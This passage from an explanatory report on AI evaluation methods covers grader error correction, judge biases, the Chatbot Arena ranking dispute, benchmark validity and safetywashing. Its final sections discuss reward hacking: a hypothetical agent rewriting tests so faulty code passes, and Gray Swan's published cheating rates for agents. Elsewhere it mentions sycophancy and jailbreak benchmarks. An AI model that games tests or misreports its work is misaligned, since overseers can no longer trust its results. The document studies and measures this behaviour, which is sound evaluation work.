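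A small study gives only a rough idea of the coefficient. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of supporting software. The coefficient was 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the models' safety ranking might be nearly worthless or quite dependable. Using twice as many kinds of software and three times as many benchmarks would raise the estimate to 0.51. With so few models, a decision study is more useful for finding where the error comes from than for predicting the coefficient.

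The shares of variance can also depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds. In Messing's safety study, about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Graders' disagreement about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance when he analysed the probability of that verdict, and 87% when he analysed its log-odds. This disagreement was the largest source of variance on both scales, so the advice to use several graders stands, but the percentages would not apply to a test with a different mix of responses.

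Averaging over graders removes only errors that differ between them. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all three simulated graders, and neither the high coefficient nor the graders' close agreement with human raters revealed it. The preference showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the AI and human ratings with answer length.

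## Checking grader errors before ranking models

A preference for long answers, like the one Kishore built into the simulated graders, distorts a ranking if one model writes longer answers than the rest. Other grader errors also distort a ranking if they affect some models more than others. An engineer sorting responses mostly needs a grader that is usually right, but a reviewer ranking models also needs the grader's errors to affect all models equally.

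### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Suppose a grader looks for misbehaviour. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If a share α of a model's responses are bad, the grader rightly flags TPR × α of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). The rate that an evaluator should expect to see is the sum:

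observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their work on attack success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems that each misbehave half the time.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

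Both systems misbehave 50% of the time, and the grader is equally accurate on both. But the observed rate is 46% for system A (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) and 60% for system B (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5), so B appears much worse. Even if B misbehaved only 30% of the time, its observed rate would be 48%, still higher than A's.

An engineer could use this grader, since 83% of the responses it flags from A and 75% of those it flags from B are bad. It could also rank the systems correctly if its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) were the same for both. The observed gap between the systems would then be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 6 but have the same sign.

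Graders err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. Some methods add gibberish to a request, which may lead the model to produce confused text that common graders count as a successful attack. Few studies report grader errors separately for each model, so readers usually can't tell whether the errors were uneven.

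### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

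To find the error rates, an expert judges a random sample of each model's responses, preferably without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample is finite, so the rates are uncertain too. If the grader marks n responses, and the sample contains m₁ bad responses and m₀ acceptable ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

√[ p(1 − p)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)

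where p is the observed rate. The divisor, TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad responses equally often. The correction becomes unstable as J approaches 0, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error above the line. The table assumes a true rate of 50%, 1,000 independent graded responses, and a sample with 100 responses of each kind.

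| TPR | FPR | J | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | ±6 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | ±11 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | ±24 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | ±76 |

A grader like the one in the last row is useless for this purpose. Grading more responses wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert's sample.

The method works well with a good grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, so J was 0.84. The study then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout.

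Checking the grader on a sample of one model's responses and reusing those error rates for other models saves labour, but it is risky when the aim is to compare models. Lee and colleagues show that this is sound if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Fiedler (2026) tested a case where they don't in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

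| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with a sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error worse. Using separate samples removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the accuracy in the expert's sample and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the remaining responses, giving those verdicts less weight if they predict the truth poorly. It ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

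Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model, with an interval, before trusting any comparison. Similar values of J are reassuring but don't guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values of J didn't clearly differ, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. If the grader is poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most welcome answer.

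### What language-model graders favour

Language models tend to favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the figure was 0.53 to 0.62.

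Naming the writer of each answer slightly reduced the graders' preference for their own answers, so recognising their own names is an unlikely cause. Perhaps a model writes to the same standards it uses for grading. Whatever the cause, the ranking is biased if the only grader is one of the models being ranked. If all eight models grade, each is only one of its own eight graders. Its preference for itself then raises it by only about 0.15 positions, and its rivals get a similar boost. A panel of models from a single company offers less protection. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

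Many graders also favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 graders pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from that by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a grader can be consistent and still be biased. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, the graders chose whichever answer came first in 18.9% of English comparisons and whichever came second in 2.2%.

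A grader's preference for answers in a particular position is fairly easy to deal with when ranking models. If every pair appears in both orders, the preference helps both models equally and mainly makes their results look closer than they are. A preference for long answers is harder to deal with, because a model that writes longer answers keeps its advantage when the order is swapped.

Studies disagree about how much length affects graders. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, with every grader below 0.011 and Llama 3.3 70B at 0.001. Yet *PRIMEAPE* found that the same model favoured longer answers 9.9 points more strongly than people did. When people rated two answers as equal but a grader chose one, it chose the longer 68.7% of the time. A correlation across all pairs may miss a preference that matters mostly when two answers are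 about equally good, as they often are when the models are close.

The direction of length bias also varies between graders. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which included answers padded with extra text, Llama and two other graders preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for length and has to test each grader on the task it will be used for. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th of the 21 graders for agreement with people on chat questions, but 20th on a benchmark where the better answer was objectively correct.

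### How votes become a ranking

People's votes can also rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a score θ such that

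P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change how probable the votes are. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) explains that scores from separate sets of comparisons therefore can't be compared. For example, if one model scores 1,400 for text and another scores 1,400 for images, we can't use those scores to predict how the two would do against each other.

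Arena scales its ratings so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means odds of 10<sup>100/400</sup>, or 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning a vote that isn't a tie. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. That prediction may be wrong if, for example, voters judge A and B mainly on code but B and C mainly on poetry.

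The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model X wins 70% of votes against model Y on coding prompts but 40% on everything else. If coding makes up a fifth of the prompts, X wins 46% of the votes and ranks below Y. If coding makes up half, X wins 55% and ranks above Y.

Arena's voters share some of AI graders' tastes, including a liking for long, well-formatted answers. When Arena adjusted its scores for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A preference for such answers is an error if someone reads the ranking as a measure of accuracy, but not if they want to know what voters prefer.

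### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Companies could also influence their scores by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta, Google and a few other companies could do this. Meta tested the most private variants, 27, while Google tested 10 in early 2025.

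Every score is partly luck, so the best of many scores is probably too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points too high. It would appear to have a 53% chance of beating an equally good model instead of 50%. That small advantage could move the copy up several places where scores are close together.

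Arena replied that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error and so gave no evidence of a real difference. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best score benefits from this kind of noise. Arena's stronger point was that the advantage fades as new votes arrive for the published model. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that a simulation in the paper showing much larger gains had assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

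More votes don't remove the advantage if the private versions really differ. In that case, the company publishes the version that Arena's visitors like best, which may not be the best for anyone else or the one the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version.

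The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, filling 70% of a model's training mix with Arena data raised its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI grader, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across models doesn't show that training one model to do better on ArenaHard would raise its Arena score as much.

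Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement.

Arena has since changed several of its methods, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since July 2025 it has given less weight to common kinds of match-up. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version, and has removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also shows a rank spread, which is the best and worst place each model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

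In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes covered more coding and longer prompts, but they also introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the response on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases by estimating them along with the scores.

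Some of Arena's newer rankings depend on AI graders. Since October 2026, its ranking of models that carry out tasks on a computer has used a language model to decide which commands failed. If that grader made more mistakes on some models than on others, the errors would distort the ranking, as they did in the example of systems A and B.

### What a ranking by votes can support

An Arena ranking can support a claim such as "Arena's voters tend to prefer model A's responses to model B's on the prompts they enter", if the gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The size of the gap is also worth stating, because the top model may win only 52 votes in 100 against the second. The ranking is much weaker evidence of accuracy or honesty, because people often ask about things they don't know and may well vote for a confident, misleading response.

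The company in the running example could reasonably use the leaderboard to pick three or four models to try. It would then need to test those models on its customers' questions and have an expert check a sample of each model's responses to find out which one misleads customers least.

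## Testing whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for

The company might also look for a benchmark named after the quality it wants, such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions. A score of 80% shows only that a model answered about 654 of these questions correctly, not that it is truthful in general.

Calling the model truthful requires the kinds of evidence Salaudeen and colleagues describe. The questions should cover the main ways of being untruthful, including inventing a source or leaving out a risk. The scores should agree with other tests of truthfulness (convergent evidence) and not just reflect something else, such as medical knowledge (discriminant evidence). They should also predict something outside the test, such as how often customers end up misinformed.

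Claims that a model "can reason" or "is safe" need evidence that the test used measures reasoning or safety. In the NIST blog post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman note that people often claim mathematical reasoning when a benchmark measured only accuracy on maths problems. They also list as an open question how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

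### What benchmark makers usually check

Most benchmark makers provide only part of this evidence. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read the papers that introduced 445 benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark should measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence or argument that the benchmark measures what it should, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks that measure similar things. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

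The percentages are approximate because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers only leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid for measuring how well models solve such problems. Its makers also present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but that claim is harder to defend, because a model can fail a problem by misreading it or getting the arithmetic wrong. Bean and colleagues would measure these skills separately. Models also do much worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so they have probably memorised some of the originals.

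### Comparing rankings across 56 benchmarks

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities, each by several methods. If a questionnaire and an interview both measure anxiety, their results should agree more closely than the results of two questionnaires, one about anxiety and one about anger. If the two questionnaires agree more, the scores partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

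In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. They then compared the correlations for pairs within a group with those for pairs from different groups.

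They first dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. On four, the best models scored hardly better than the median model. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Models were instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

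Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, and so did knowledge benchmarks. But the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark were about as similar as those from two reasoning benchmarks, so there was convergent evidence without discriminant evidence. A high score on one of these benchmarks is a reason to think that a model is generally capable, but a weak reason to think that it is better at reasoning than at recalling facts.

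The average correlation within groups was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. Among benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests, and of detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Two tests of "bias" can both be accurate and still give conflicting results, since a model might avoid stereotypes in stories but treat loan applicants unfairly. A buyer who reads that a model is "less biased" therefore needs to know which test the claim refers to.

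Refusal benchmarks reward models for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for turning down harmless ones. The two groups separated as intended, with an average correlation of −0.42 between them, as we would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

The method of testing also affected the rankings. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far better than scores from two tests of gender bias did, by 0.72 on average. The opposite should be true if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks matched in their use of an AI grader predicted similar rankings better than whether they shared a concept. That result is less convincing, because AI graders scored only refusal benchmarks in that comparison. All the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks therefore counted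 as having the same format, and they tend to rank models alike anyway.

A benchmark can also correlate more strongly with benchmarks of a different trait than with those of the trait it is named for. One example from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference is modest, but BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported from the benchmarks in the study.

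Eight of the study's nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so old, weak models don't explain those eight. However, the study didn't control for general ability, which could make very different benchmarks rank models alike.

### What a factor adds to an average

A factor is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain why scores rise and fall together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the standard version. With a single factor f, and scores rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a model's score on benchmark j is

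score<sub>j</sub> = λ<sub>j</sub> f + e<sub>j</sub>

The loading λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly benchmark j reflects the factor f, and the error e<sub>j</sub> is everything else that affects the score. If the errors are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate only because they share f, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose two maths benchmarks and a history benchmark each have a loading of 0.8 on general ability. If general ability were all they shared, every pair would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something else, which could be mathematical ability or a question format that only those two use.

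An average gives every benchmark equal weight and can be computed even when the benchmarks don't measure the same ability. A factor model gives more weight to benchmarks that reflect the factor strongly, and it can fit the data badly, which is a sign that one number isn't enough to summarize the scores. The same choice arises with the questions inside a benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions. They want evaluators to state which idea of capability they are using, and don't claim that either method is always right.

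One factor usually explains most of the variation in capability scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90% across five benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete data.

Finding a general factor in models' benchmark scores doesn't prove that they have a general intelligence like the one psychologists infer in people. Kearns argues that the factor largely reflects model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. That may overstate the role of size, since in a study of 591 models that Kearns describes, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Still, people have nothing comparable to a parameter count, and a method borrowed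 from human testing doesn't account for it.

Kearns therefore adds size to the equations, so that size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted better than an ordinary factor model and no longer had a single dominant factor.

Adjusting for general ability can also reveal narrower abilities. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models on tasks that its designers had sorted into families. The adjustment lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.66 to 0.09. The adjusted correlation averaged 0.38 for tasks in the same family and 0.07 for tasks in different families, which is the discriminant evidence that was missing for reasoning and knowledge.

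These methods require many models that differ from one another, and there may not be enough. Factor analysis treats the models as a sample from a stable population. Kearns doubts that such a population exists, because companies may release only the models that test well and new models quickly replace old ones. Leaderboards also contain many redundant entries. The study of 591 models started with 3,862, which its researchers narrowed down using clustering methods and their own judgement.

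Small samples can produce misleading correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

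### Safety scores that track capability

The best-known test of whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It combined each model's results on a dozen capability benchmarks into one score, using the direction in which the models differed most. It then correlated this score with results on each safety benchmark, counting higher as safer throughout. These are some of the results for 26 chat models.

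| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Finding the answer in the passage | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
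| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability about as strongly as the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (about 0.82). More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a buyer who treated capability as a sign of safety would have been wrong on that measure.

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect what it measures as much as its topic does. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when it was measured by the Brier score, a common measure, but 0.20 when it was measured only by the gap between confidence and accuracy.

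A high correlation doesn't by itself show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. A model that knows more may in fact repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. But a developer whose larger model scores higher on TruthfulQA hasn't necessarily found a new way to make models honest. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

A study of robot planning shows how capability can raise a safety score. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), the share of safe plans was almost exactly the share of workable plans multiplied by a measure of safety awareness. If a small model's plans worked 50% of the time and its safety awareness was 50%, 25% of its plans would be safe. A larger model with the same awareness, whose plans worked 90% of the time, would reach 45%. Among the open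 models in the study, awareness stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of size.

Newer tests of what models do, rather than what they know, mostly show a weaker link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their Arena ratings. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA scores into a measure of knowledge, which had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 with more models, so a moderate link is possible.

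Wang and colleagues also found good convergent evidence for one benchmark, AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. After they adjusted for knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with the jailbreak results, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports treating AgentHarm as a measure of that compliance, but not of safety in general.

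AgentHarm can also reward incompetence, because it counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores, had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89. It may have refused the tasks or failed to finish them. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so readers should also check the refusal rate.

Sometimes a much simpler check reveals a problem. R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of agents' actions are safe, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines these two rates:

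2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### Releasing results for each item

A total score hides many of these problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, each model's response and its score, along with the test conditions. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

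One bAbI task is supposed to measure basic deduction. A typical puzzle says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups matched the answer words. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore partly reflect which animals they tend to name, a tendency that may arise because wolves seem frightening.

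Results on individual questions can also reveal faulty ones. On most good questions, models that do well on the rest of the test answer correctly more often. Scores on one MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on the rest of the test, but for other questions the correlation was near zero or negative. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong.

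The main objection to making questions and answers public is contamination. They can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. The paper replies that a public list also helps developers filter the questions out and helps outsiders check whether they did. But this works only if developers want to filter, and the list also benefits a developer who wants a high score, so the paper's other suggestions, such as keeping some questions secret or delaying publication, seem necessary. Publishing scores without the questions would be safer still, but then nobody could have noticed the pattern in bAbI's answers.

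The effort of sharing responses is a smaller obstacle for any one evaluator, who has already generated them and mainly needs to convert, check and upload them. A shared archive also needs continuing maintenance. But without one, researchers may have to produce their own data, which took Desai and colleagues about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. They have released that data.

### Using a benchmark without a clean construct

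Some users may not care what a benchmark measures as long as it predicts something useful. The Apgar score for newborns adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues mention it as a measure whose parts needn't correlate. A company could likewise add up separate checks for leaked data, dangerous advice and abusive language without claiming that they reflect a single underlying trait called "safety".

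Benchmark results can also help predict how well models will do on other tasks. Kearns describes a study by Ruan and colleagues that reduced 77 models' results on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, without having to decide whether any of those numbers measured "reasoning". They used results from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, and their predictions were better than those based on model size or training compute. But Kearns's own statistical model, which allows for measurement error, predicted results on left-out tasks more accurately, so a clearer idea of what the scores measure may also help prediction.

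People who use a benchmark this way still need evidence that it predicts the outcome they care about for the kinds of model they are choosing between. They also need to renew that evidence, since developers may start training for the benchmark. The company could compare its shortlisted models' TruthfulQA scores with how often each model misleads people when answering questions from the company's customers. With four models, though, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24. The company would also have already measured what it wanted to know, so it could choose a model without using TruthfulQA.

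## Judging a model's dispositions from its behaviour in tests

People who call a model honest or reckless usually expect it to behave the same way outside the test. The evidence is narrower than that. Anthropic, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". (An eval is a test of an AI model.)

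Suppose someone tells an AI agent not to touch the tests that check its code, and it rewrites one so that faulty code passes. "The agent cheated" describes a single run, and the log of that run is enough to prove it. "It cheats in about 10% of runs on tasks like this" gives a rate, and establishing it takes many runs on a fair sample of such tasks. "It's a cheat" attributes a disposition to the model, which implies that it will cheat in other kinds of work too, and more than other models would. A rate from one kind of task gives little support to either prediction.

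### Consistency in people

Psychologists argued for decades about how to infer character from behaviour. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in lessons, in games and at home. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another, and the correlation between two such tests was typically around 0.2. Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded 0.3. He concluded that psychologists had greatly overestimated how consistent people are.

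A correlation of 0.2 between two tests doesn't help much to predict what one child will do. If half the children cheat on each test, 60% of those who cheat on the first will cheat on the second, and so will 40% of those who were honest on the first.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is like a single exam question, too unreliable to show much by itself. He had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day was a poor guide to another, but averages over many days agreed well. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how well:

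R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between behaviour on two single occasions, and R is the correlation between two averages, each over n occasions. If the behaviour has a variance of 1, a share r of that variance persists from one occasion to the next, and the remaining 1 − r changes every time. Averaging over n occasions leaves the persistent part unchanged and divides the rest by n. R is the persistent share of the average's variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/n), which simplifies to the formula. If r is 0.2, averages over 20 occasions correlate at 4/4.8, or 0.83.

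Mischel and Epstein could both be right, because they were predicting different things. On these figures, a person's average over 20 occasions correlates at 0.83 with their average over another 20, but at only 0.41 with their behaviour on the next single occasion.

Averaging also strengthens whatever the occasions have in common, which may be much narrower than character. Suppose half of the persistent variance comes from a tendency to cheat anywhere, and half from a tendency to cheat in exams. Averages over two sets of 20 exams still correlate at 0.83. But if half of the persistent variance in card games likewise comes from a separate tendency to cheat at cards, an average over 20 exams correlates with one over 20 card games at only 0.42, and adding more exams and card games could never raise that above 0.5. Watching a child once in each of 20 different settings measures the general tendency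 better. Two such averages, with no settings in common, would correlate at 0.69.

Mischel and Philip Peake found something similar in a 1982 study of college students' conscientiousness. Averaging over occasions made each habit look much more stable over time, but the correlation between different conscientious habits was only about 0.13. In later work with Yuichi Shoda, Mischel argued that the pattern across situations is itself a stable part of personality. At a summer camp, one child might regularly become aggressive when warned by an adult, and another when teased by other children. The two could be equally aggressive on average, but a counsellor would still want to know which situations provoke each child.

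### Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or satisfying the scoring system or the letter of a task in a way the task's author would reject. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models.

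| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each of the 25 scenarios can contribute at most 4 percentage points to a model's average, so the 62-point gap between the top and bottom of the table must come from at least 16 scenarios. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could come from just one, in which Claude nearly always cheats and GPT rarely does. Faisal notes that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

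The large differences would hold even under much more pessimistic assumptions about the data. If Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others, and scenarios in the same environment were so alike that the benchmark amounted to 11 independent observations, the interval would run from roughly 34% to 91%, still far above the figure for Claude Opus 5.5. The results support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Claude Opus 5.5 in scenarios like Gray Swan's, but they don't establish which of the top few models cheats least.

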